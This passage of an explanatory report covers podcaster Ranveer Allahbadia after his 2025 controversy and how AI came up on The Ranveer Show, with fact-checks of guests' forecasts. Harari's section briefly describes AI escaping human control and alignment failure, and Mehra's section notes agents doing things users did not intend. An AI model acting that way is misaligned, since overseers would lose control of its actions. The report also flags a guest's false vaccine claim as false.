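The show's output was down for longer than the ban lasted. The English edition went from episode 438 in late August 2024 to episode 486 in mid-April 2025, about 1.4 episodes a week, down from two. That is a shortfall of around 19 episodes, or more than nine weeks at the earlier rate, and the ban accounts for less than two of those weeks. He may have slowed down before February, or taken longer to return than the court required. By May 2025 the edition was back to roughly two a week.

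Some advertisers were openly hostile. afaqs (2025) reported that Azazul Haque, a senior executive at the agency Creativeland Asia, called Allahbadia and Raina "scumbags" on LinkedIn and wrote that he would avoid working with them. After the show had permission to resume, Pinkvilla's *Ranveer Allahbadia Row* described brands cancelling deals with other influencers too. On 10 April, Kamble's *Mistake vs malice* (2025) asked his friends in advertising and marketing to keep working with Allahbadia. Kamble is a friend of Allahbadia, but he would have had little reason to write the article if all the sponsors had returned.

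Sponsors matter because YouTube advertising revenue probably could not support the company. Outlook Business reported that his channels earned about 3.5 million rupees a month. Divided among 280 employees, that is 12,500 rupees each a month, before any other costs. Both numbers are uncertain, and a higher headcount helped his case in court. If the headcount is right, his staff is larger than Shamani's, which Sataua puts at nearly 200.

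*Creators in a funk over BeerBiceps row* (Bagai and Yadav, 2025), in the financial newspaper Mint, reported that creators who had nothing to do with the show were pulling videos and censoring their own work within ten days of the remark. Monk-E survived and listed an agency award in April 2026. The available accounts do not show what Monk-E lost because of the row, or whether it hurt Level SuperMind and SkillHouse.

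### Where he stands in late 2026

Storyboard18 reported that, in his first public question session after the row, Allahbadia said Raina would be back and that "all of us have gotten closer". Raina did come back, and the British film board's (BBFC) entry for *India's Got Latent* (2026) lists a Netflix release on 20 June 2026, with a warning for crude humour and language. The friendship looks less certain. In April 2026, after Raina took digs at him in *Still Alive*, Allahbadia answered "Kaun [who] Samay? My time is now", a pun on Raina's first name, which means "time" in Hindi.

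His comments about his trade still get attention. In August 2026, Hindustan Times' *Ranveer Allahbadia says content creation pays better than film industry* (2026) reported his view that only the top 30 people in Bollywood make real money, while many creators can build a career without being famous. Later that month, he denied writing a post that insulted the comedian Kunal Kamra's appearance. *Fake News Is A Rampant Reality* (Fernandes, 2026) quotes him as saying he was "too busy building" to speak ill of others.

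Allahbadia was still facing criticism and trolling when he posted from Bali that he had needed to cleanse his soul as well as his body, according to Patrika's *सिर्फ शरीर नहीं, आत्मा भी शुद्ध करनी थी* (2026), a Hindi news report from 4 December. Patrika also describes a large group of users defending him, but it quotes only a few comments, so the report is a poor guide to public opinion. One user complained that audiences had gone back to following Raina while Allahbadia still got hateful comments everywhere. Another told him to stop talking nonsense because he had got somebody's show shut down, though by then the show had been on Netflix for more than five months.

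## How did technology and AI become subjects of the podcast, and what was said?

Technology first came up on The Ranveer Show as a subject for speculation. Allahbadia opened episode 67, an early interview with the entrepreneur and author Ankur Warikoo, by asking whether he lives in a simulation, a world generated by somebody else's computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea famous in 2003, and people can enjoy it without knowing how computers work. It is similar in appeal to parallel universes, a topic Allahbadia was covering by 2021.

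OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within seven months, at least five guests had talked about AI on the English edition, mostly about jobs and which countries would lead.

### Is Google the new East India Company?

The first of the five was probably Rajiv Malhotra, an Indian-American author and activist. BeerBiceps' *A Cyber World War Is Coming*, an undated summary of his interview on Allahbadia's company website, introduces him as a renowned computer scientist. Other sites that link to the summary list the interview as episode 288. Episode 306 came out on 19 May 2023, so at two English episodes a week, Malhotra's probably came out in mid-March.

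Malhotra expected AI to wipe out many jobs. He also said that the United States and China were competing to win the AI race, and that by 2030 the winner would start to colonise other countries by taking over their economies.

He based the argument on the industrial revolution. Britain mechanised its factories before France did, so it could undersell any other manufacturing country, and Indians became its workers and customers. In his view, AI and robots will give the same advantage to the rich and powerful who control them, and companies like Google will act like the East India Company, the British trading company that came to rule much of India. He said China avoided this by building its own social media platforms, and that India should do the same. Industrialists would pay the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) to create startups, and Indians would keep ownership.

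The part about factories is sound. In the nineteenth century, machine-made British cotton undercut Indian spinners and weavers, and India went from exporting cloth to importing it. The part about the East India Company is much weaker. The Company took control of Bengal in 1757 and won the right to collect taxes there in 1765, decades before steam engines drove many British mills. It ruled with an army and land revenue. It had also made much of its money by selling Indian cloth in Britain, and large imports of British cotton came mostly after Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813.

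Google has no army in India and can't tax anyone there. The Indian government can also block foreign technology, as it did in 2020 when it banned the Chinese-owned app TikTok. That ban is a problem for Malhotra's remedy too. Indian apps gained users, but much of TikTok's audience moved to Instagram and YouTube, which are American. China kept those platforms out as well as building its own.

A more modest worry about dependence remains. A country that rents its AI from abroad sends money out and could lose access in a dispute. Malhotra was right about the two leaders. In December 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. But the open-weight models make his colonial picture less convincing, because an Indian company can run one on its own computers without permission from anyone in China. Allahbadia's own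 business is a better example of dependence, since he published a warning about Google on YouTube, which Google owns.

### Chavda's forecast for 2030

Abhijit Chavda, the physicist and commentator who later explained Oppenheimer on the show, was more optimistic about AI in April 2023. In BeerBiceps' *Abhijit Chavda UNFILTERED*, he called it a boon that was improving exponentially and would soon help find new drugs, including antibiotics for resistant infections.

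The website's summaries put nearly everything in quotation marks but often don't name the speaker, and the wording can't be exact. This summary has "neutral network" for "neural network" and "static" where the speaker must have meant "statistics". The passages on AI are most likely Chavda's, since he was there to explain it.

He was right about antibiotics, at least in the laboratory. In May 2023, researchers at McMaster University and MIT reported that machine learning had helped them find abaucin, a compound that kills a dangerous hospital bacterium but is still a long way from being an approved drug.

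He said that neural networks recreate the network inside the brain, and that people give them data until they learn the pattern. Neurons inspired the design of neural networks, but the networks are not copies of a brain. His second claim is a fair summary of training. A neural network is a large set of simple calculations, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

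Chavda also said that versions of ChatGPT differed mainly in the amount of training data. That was incomplete even then, because OpenAI had turned a text predictor into a usable chatbot partly by having people rate its answers and training it to produce the kind they preferred. Better training methods have mattered a great deal since then, so more data is a poor explanation of the progress up to 2026.

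He noted that AI sometimes answers as if it were self-aware when people ask the right questions or "gaslight" it. He was probably thinking of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange statements to testers had made headlines that February. A model trained on human writing can produce such sentences whether or not it is aware.

Allahbadia's boldest forecast was that AI would replace many creative professions by the end of the decade. He had expected powerful robots and was shocked that chatbots came first. As of December 2026, the forecast has about three years left. AI can now do much of the work of illustrators, copywriters and designers, and some of them have lost commissions, but no major creative profession has disappeared. Replacing a profession takes more than doing its typical tasks, because clients also pay for someone to work out what they want and take the blame if it goes wrong.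 By 2030, AI seems more likely to have shrunk many creative professions than to have replaced them.

*Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), an episode of Carnegie India's podcast, presents a slower timetable than Malhotra's or Chavda's. In it, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, argues that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, whose effects will unfold over decades. AI capabilities have since advanced much faster than that comparison suggests. Kapoor's view holds up better for employment, because companies take years to reorganise their work around a new tool.

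The same summary of Chavda's interview contains the false and dangerous claim that Covid vaccines used abroad had killed more people than the virus. Countries had reported nearly seven million Covid deaths to the World Health Organization by then, and deaths caused by vaccines are very rare. BeerBiceps published the claim uncorrected, below an introduction describing Chavda as someone the world could call a polymath. The summary is therefore decent evidence of what viewers heard about AI, but it doesn't show that any of it was true.

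### Two ministers and a space scientist

Three more AI conversations came out within 16 days in June 2023, according to MyPodcastData's timed chapters. Abhijit Iyer-Mitra, a commentator on defence and foreign policy, spent four minutes on the future of AI in an episode about China and North Korea released on 8 June. In an episode released on 16 June, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spent less than three minutes on AI's role in geopolitics and more than four on quantum computing, a much less mature technology.

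Rajeev Chandrasekhar was the obvious person to ask about AI because he was a junior minister responsible for electronics and information technology. He also held the skills and entrepreneurship portfolio, the only one listed in the show notes for 24 June, which wrongly described him as a cabinet minister. AI was in the episode's title and took up two chapters, nearly eight of its 70 minutes. One chapter was called "Why Artificial Intelligence wasn't introduced in India". The premise is odd because the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, had published a national AI strategy in 2018, although India had no rival to ChatGPT.

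In an August 2024 episode, S. Somanath, then head of the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), talked about AI and robotics for about nine of the 104 minutes. This was the longest chapter in the episode, slightly longer than the one on aliens and UFOs. The show notes list the topic but don't include Somanath's opinion of it.

### Harari and the loss of control

The podcast came closest to AI safety in episode 467, with Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote Sapiens. The episode must date from between the November 2024 US election and April 2025, because Allahbadia asked what would happen under Trump and the English edition had reached episode 486 by mid-April. Harari probably recorded it while in India to launch Nexus, his book about information networks.

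The data scientist Hari Thapliyal summarised the interview in *Yuval Noah Harari with BeerBiceps*, a post on his blog, dasarpai. According to the summary, Harari said AI differs from earlier technologies because it can make decisions and come up with new ideas by itself. He feared it would develop beyond human control. He blamed a race in which companies and countries don't trust one another enough to slow down and make their systems safe, and he wanted international regulation.

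Thapliyal objects that this requires the trust Harari says is missing. If distrust drives the race, a global agreement is unlikely any time soon. Harari thinks meditation can give people more clarity but doubts it would work on a global scale. Thapliyal adds that Harari criticises the big companies in the race but not China, where the government leads AI development.

The first objection shows how hard the problem is, but it doesn't defeat Harari's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear treaties without trusting each other, because each could check much of what the other was doing. The main difficulty would be checking other countries' AI work, since software is easier to hide than missiles.

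In other interviews around that time, Harari warned that AI without regulation could destroy humankind, according to The Economic Times' *Yuval Noah Harari On Information, Invasion, India*. He told ThePrint that India could lead an alliance of smaller countries that cooperate on AI. This sounds similar to Malhotra's view in The Week's *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans* (2025), but Malhotra wanted India to own its technology so that nobody could rule the country. Indian ownership would not address Harari's larger fear, because people could lose control of an Indian system as easily as an American one.

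Researchers call the technical side of this problem alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. A system that writes a computer virus for a criminal is being misused, but it has done what its user wanted. In an alignment failure, the system pursues a goal nobody gave it or carries out an instruction in a way nobody wanted. Chavda's warning about an "evil person" getting hold of AI was about misuse, and Malhotra's was about national power. Harari raised the loss of control, but Thapliyal's summary doesn't explain how a system might acquire the wrong goals or how researchers could detect them.

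### AI as career advice

By March 2026 the podcast's coverage of AI had become practical. Ansh Mehra, an AI educator, appeared in an episode advertised, in a title mixing Hindi and English, as a way for viewers to multiply their income with AI tools and agents. The 85-minute episode was entirely about AI. Its longest chapter, at more than ten minutes, was a live demonstration of how to plan a route to a high-paying job, according to Audible's *Kevin Pietersen X BeerBiceps* (2026), a listing that includes the show notes for eight episodes.

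Mehra distinguished AI tools, which answer one request at a time, from AI agents, which take a goal and carry out a series of steps towards it. The chapter on agents was called "Meet Your 'Drunk Intern'", a good image for a helper that works quickly but needs watching. However, the image makes the risk sound like clumsiness, and no chapter covered what happens when an agent competently does something its user didn't want.

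Another chapter was called "Coding is Dead, Programming is Life". Coding here means typing out instructions for a computer, and programming means deciding what the software should do and how its parts fit together. The first half of the slogan is only a mild exaggeration, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The second half is more doubtful, because AI agents increasingly plan software too.

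Mehra also covered "context engineering", which means choosing what information to give a model along with a request, and ways for businesses to appear in chatbots' answers as well as in search results. He warned about a "lazy brain" and "intellectual obesity", and said that human skills such as judgement, taste and pattern finding are becoming more valuable. Pattern finding is a strange choice, because it is what neural networks do, as Chavda had explained on the show three years earlier.

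The episode returned to Malhotra's old subject, spending about three minutes on "India's 1 Lakh Crore AI Revolution", or one trillion rupees. It is unclear what the figure refers to. The Indian government approved a research fund of that size in 2025, but the fund covers several technologies, and the government's AI programme, approved in 2024, had a budget of about 104 billion rupees. Mehra also discussed two Indian efforts to build AI models, Sarvam and BharatGen. BharatGen partly fits what Malhotra had asked for, since IIT Bombay leads it, though the government funds it rather than industrialists. Sarvam is an Indian startup, but American investors took part in its first big funding round.

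This was probably the most useful of the AI episodes for an ordinary viewer. Both men also had a reason to make viewers feel they needed new skills, since Mehra teaches people to use AI and Allahbadia sells SkillHouse courses.

### How often does AI come up?

Nine episodes are known to have covered AI.

| Date | Guest | Episode | Time on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | Ritesh Malik, entrepreneur | Hindi 132 | Unknown |
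| About March 2023 | Rajiv Malhotra | English 288 | Unknown |
| April 2023 | Abhijit Chavda | English, number unknown | Unknown |
| 8 June 2023 | Abhijit Iyer-Mitra | English 310 | 4 of 75 min |
| 16 June 2023 | S. Jaishankar | English 314 | 3 of 40 min |
| 24 June 2023 | Rajeev Chandrasekhar | English 316 | 8 of 70 min |
| 22 August 2024 | S. Somanath | English 435 | 9 of 104 min |
| Winter 2024–25 | Yuval Noah Harari | English 467 | 2 of 18 questions |
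| 27 March 2026 | Ansh Mehra | 483, probably Hindi | All 85 min |

Malik's episode was mainly about business, but its Hindi show notes in Chartable's *Every Student Must Watch* also list AI technology and whether AI will replace humans as topics. Mehra's episode number is probably from the Hindi count, because the English edition had already reached episode 519 by October 2025.

MyPodcastData lists 49 English episodes with chapters, which is the best sample for a count. Four of them, about 8 percent, name AI in the title or a chapter. Those chapters total about 24 minutes out of 70 hours. Allahbadia and Nandy spent more than twice as long on the nine *grahas* in their astrology episode.

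This sample covers only May to September 2023 and May to August 2024, with a few episodes missing, so it leaves out Malhotra, Chavda and Harari. Guests may also have brought up AI in chapters whose titles don't mention it. The true share could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for AI to be a major subject of the show.

There is less evidence for 2025. Podm8 lists 20 episodes from 12 April to 24 June, and none has AI in its title. The closest is one on "The Scary REALITY Of Brain Chips" with the neurosurgeon Alok Sharma. AI is also absent from the five September and October titles in PodcastAI's *The Ranveer Show*, three of which are about documentaries or festivals. Of the eight episodes Audible lists from 21 March to 5 April 2026, only Mehra's was about AI.

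No directory seems to list every episode. Podm8 lists 330 and Rephonic's page for *The Ranveer Show* only 210, although the English numbering alone had passed 500. Some recordings may also be mislabeled. One reviewer quoted by Rephonic complained that the Harari episode was the one with the YouTuber MrBeast.

Allahbadia's limited coverage of AI is a little surprising, because he told Curly Tales that a creator should choose subjects that "reach the global market", and few subjects have a more global audience. The description of his Hindi channel, The Ranveer Show हिंदी, lists science and technology among more than a dozen subjects but doesn't mention AI. He may not have needed another subject, since spirituality and geopolitics were already bringing in viewers.

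### What does Allahbadia think about AI?

Allahbadia's own opinions are much harder to find than his guests'. One passage in the BeerBiceps summary of Chavda's interview sounds like him, though the speaker isn't named. The speaker is eager to know how AI works and how it will affect society, and compares himself to a kid who wants to explore. That fits the beginner's manner Allahbadia adopts with politicians. Malhotra and Chavda made the forecasts about colonies and creative jobs, and nothing suggests that Allahbadia adopted them.

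Allahbadia's questions to Harari are better evidence of what interests him, because dasarpai lists them separately from the answers. He asked what everyone needs to know about AI, and whether the responsibility for keeping the human race safe lies with people like Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Harari answered that relying on them would be dangerous because nobody had elected them, although he accepted that they know things about AI that outsiders don't. The second question is the closest Allahbadia is known to have come to asking who should control AI.
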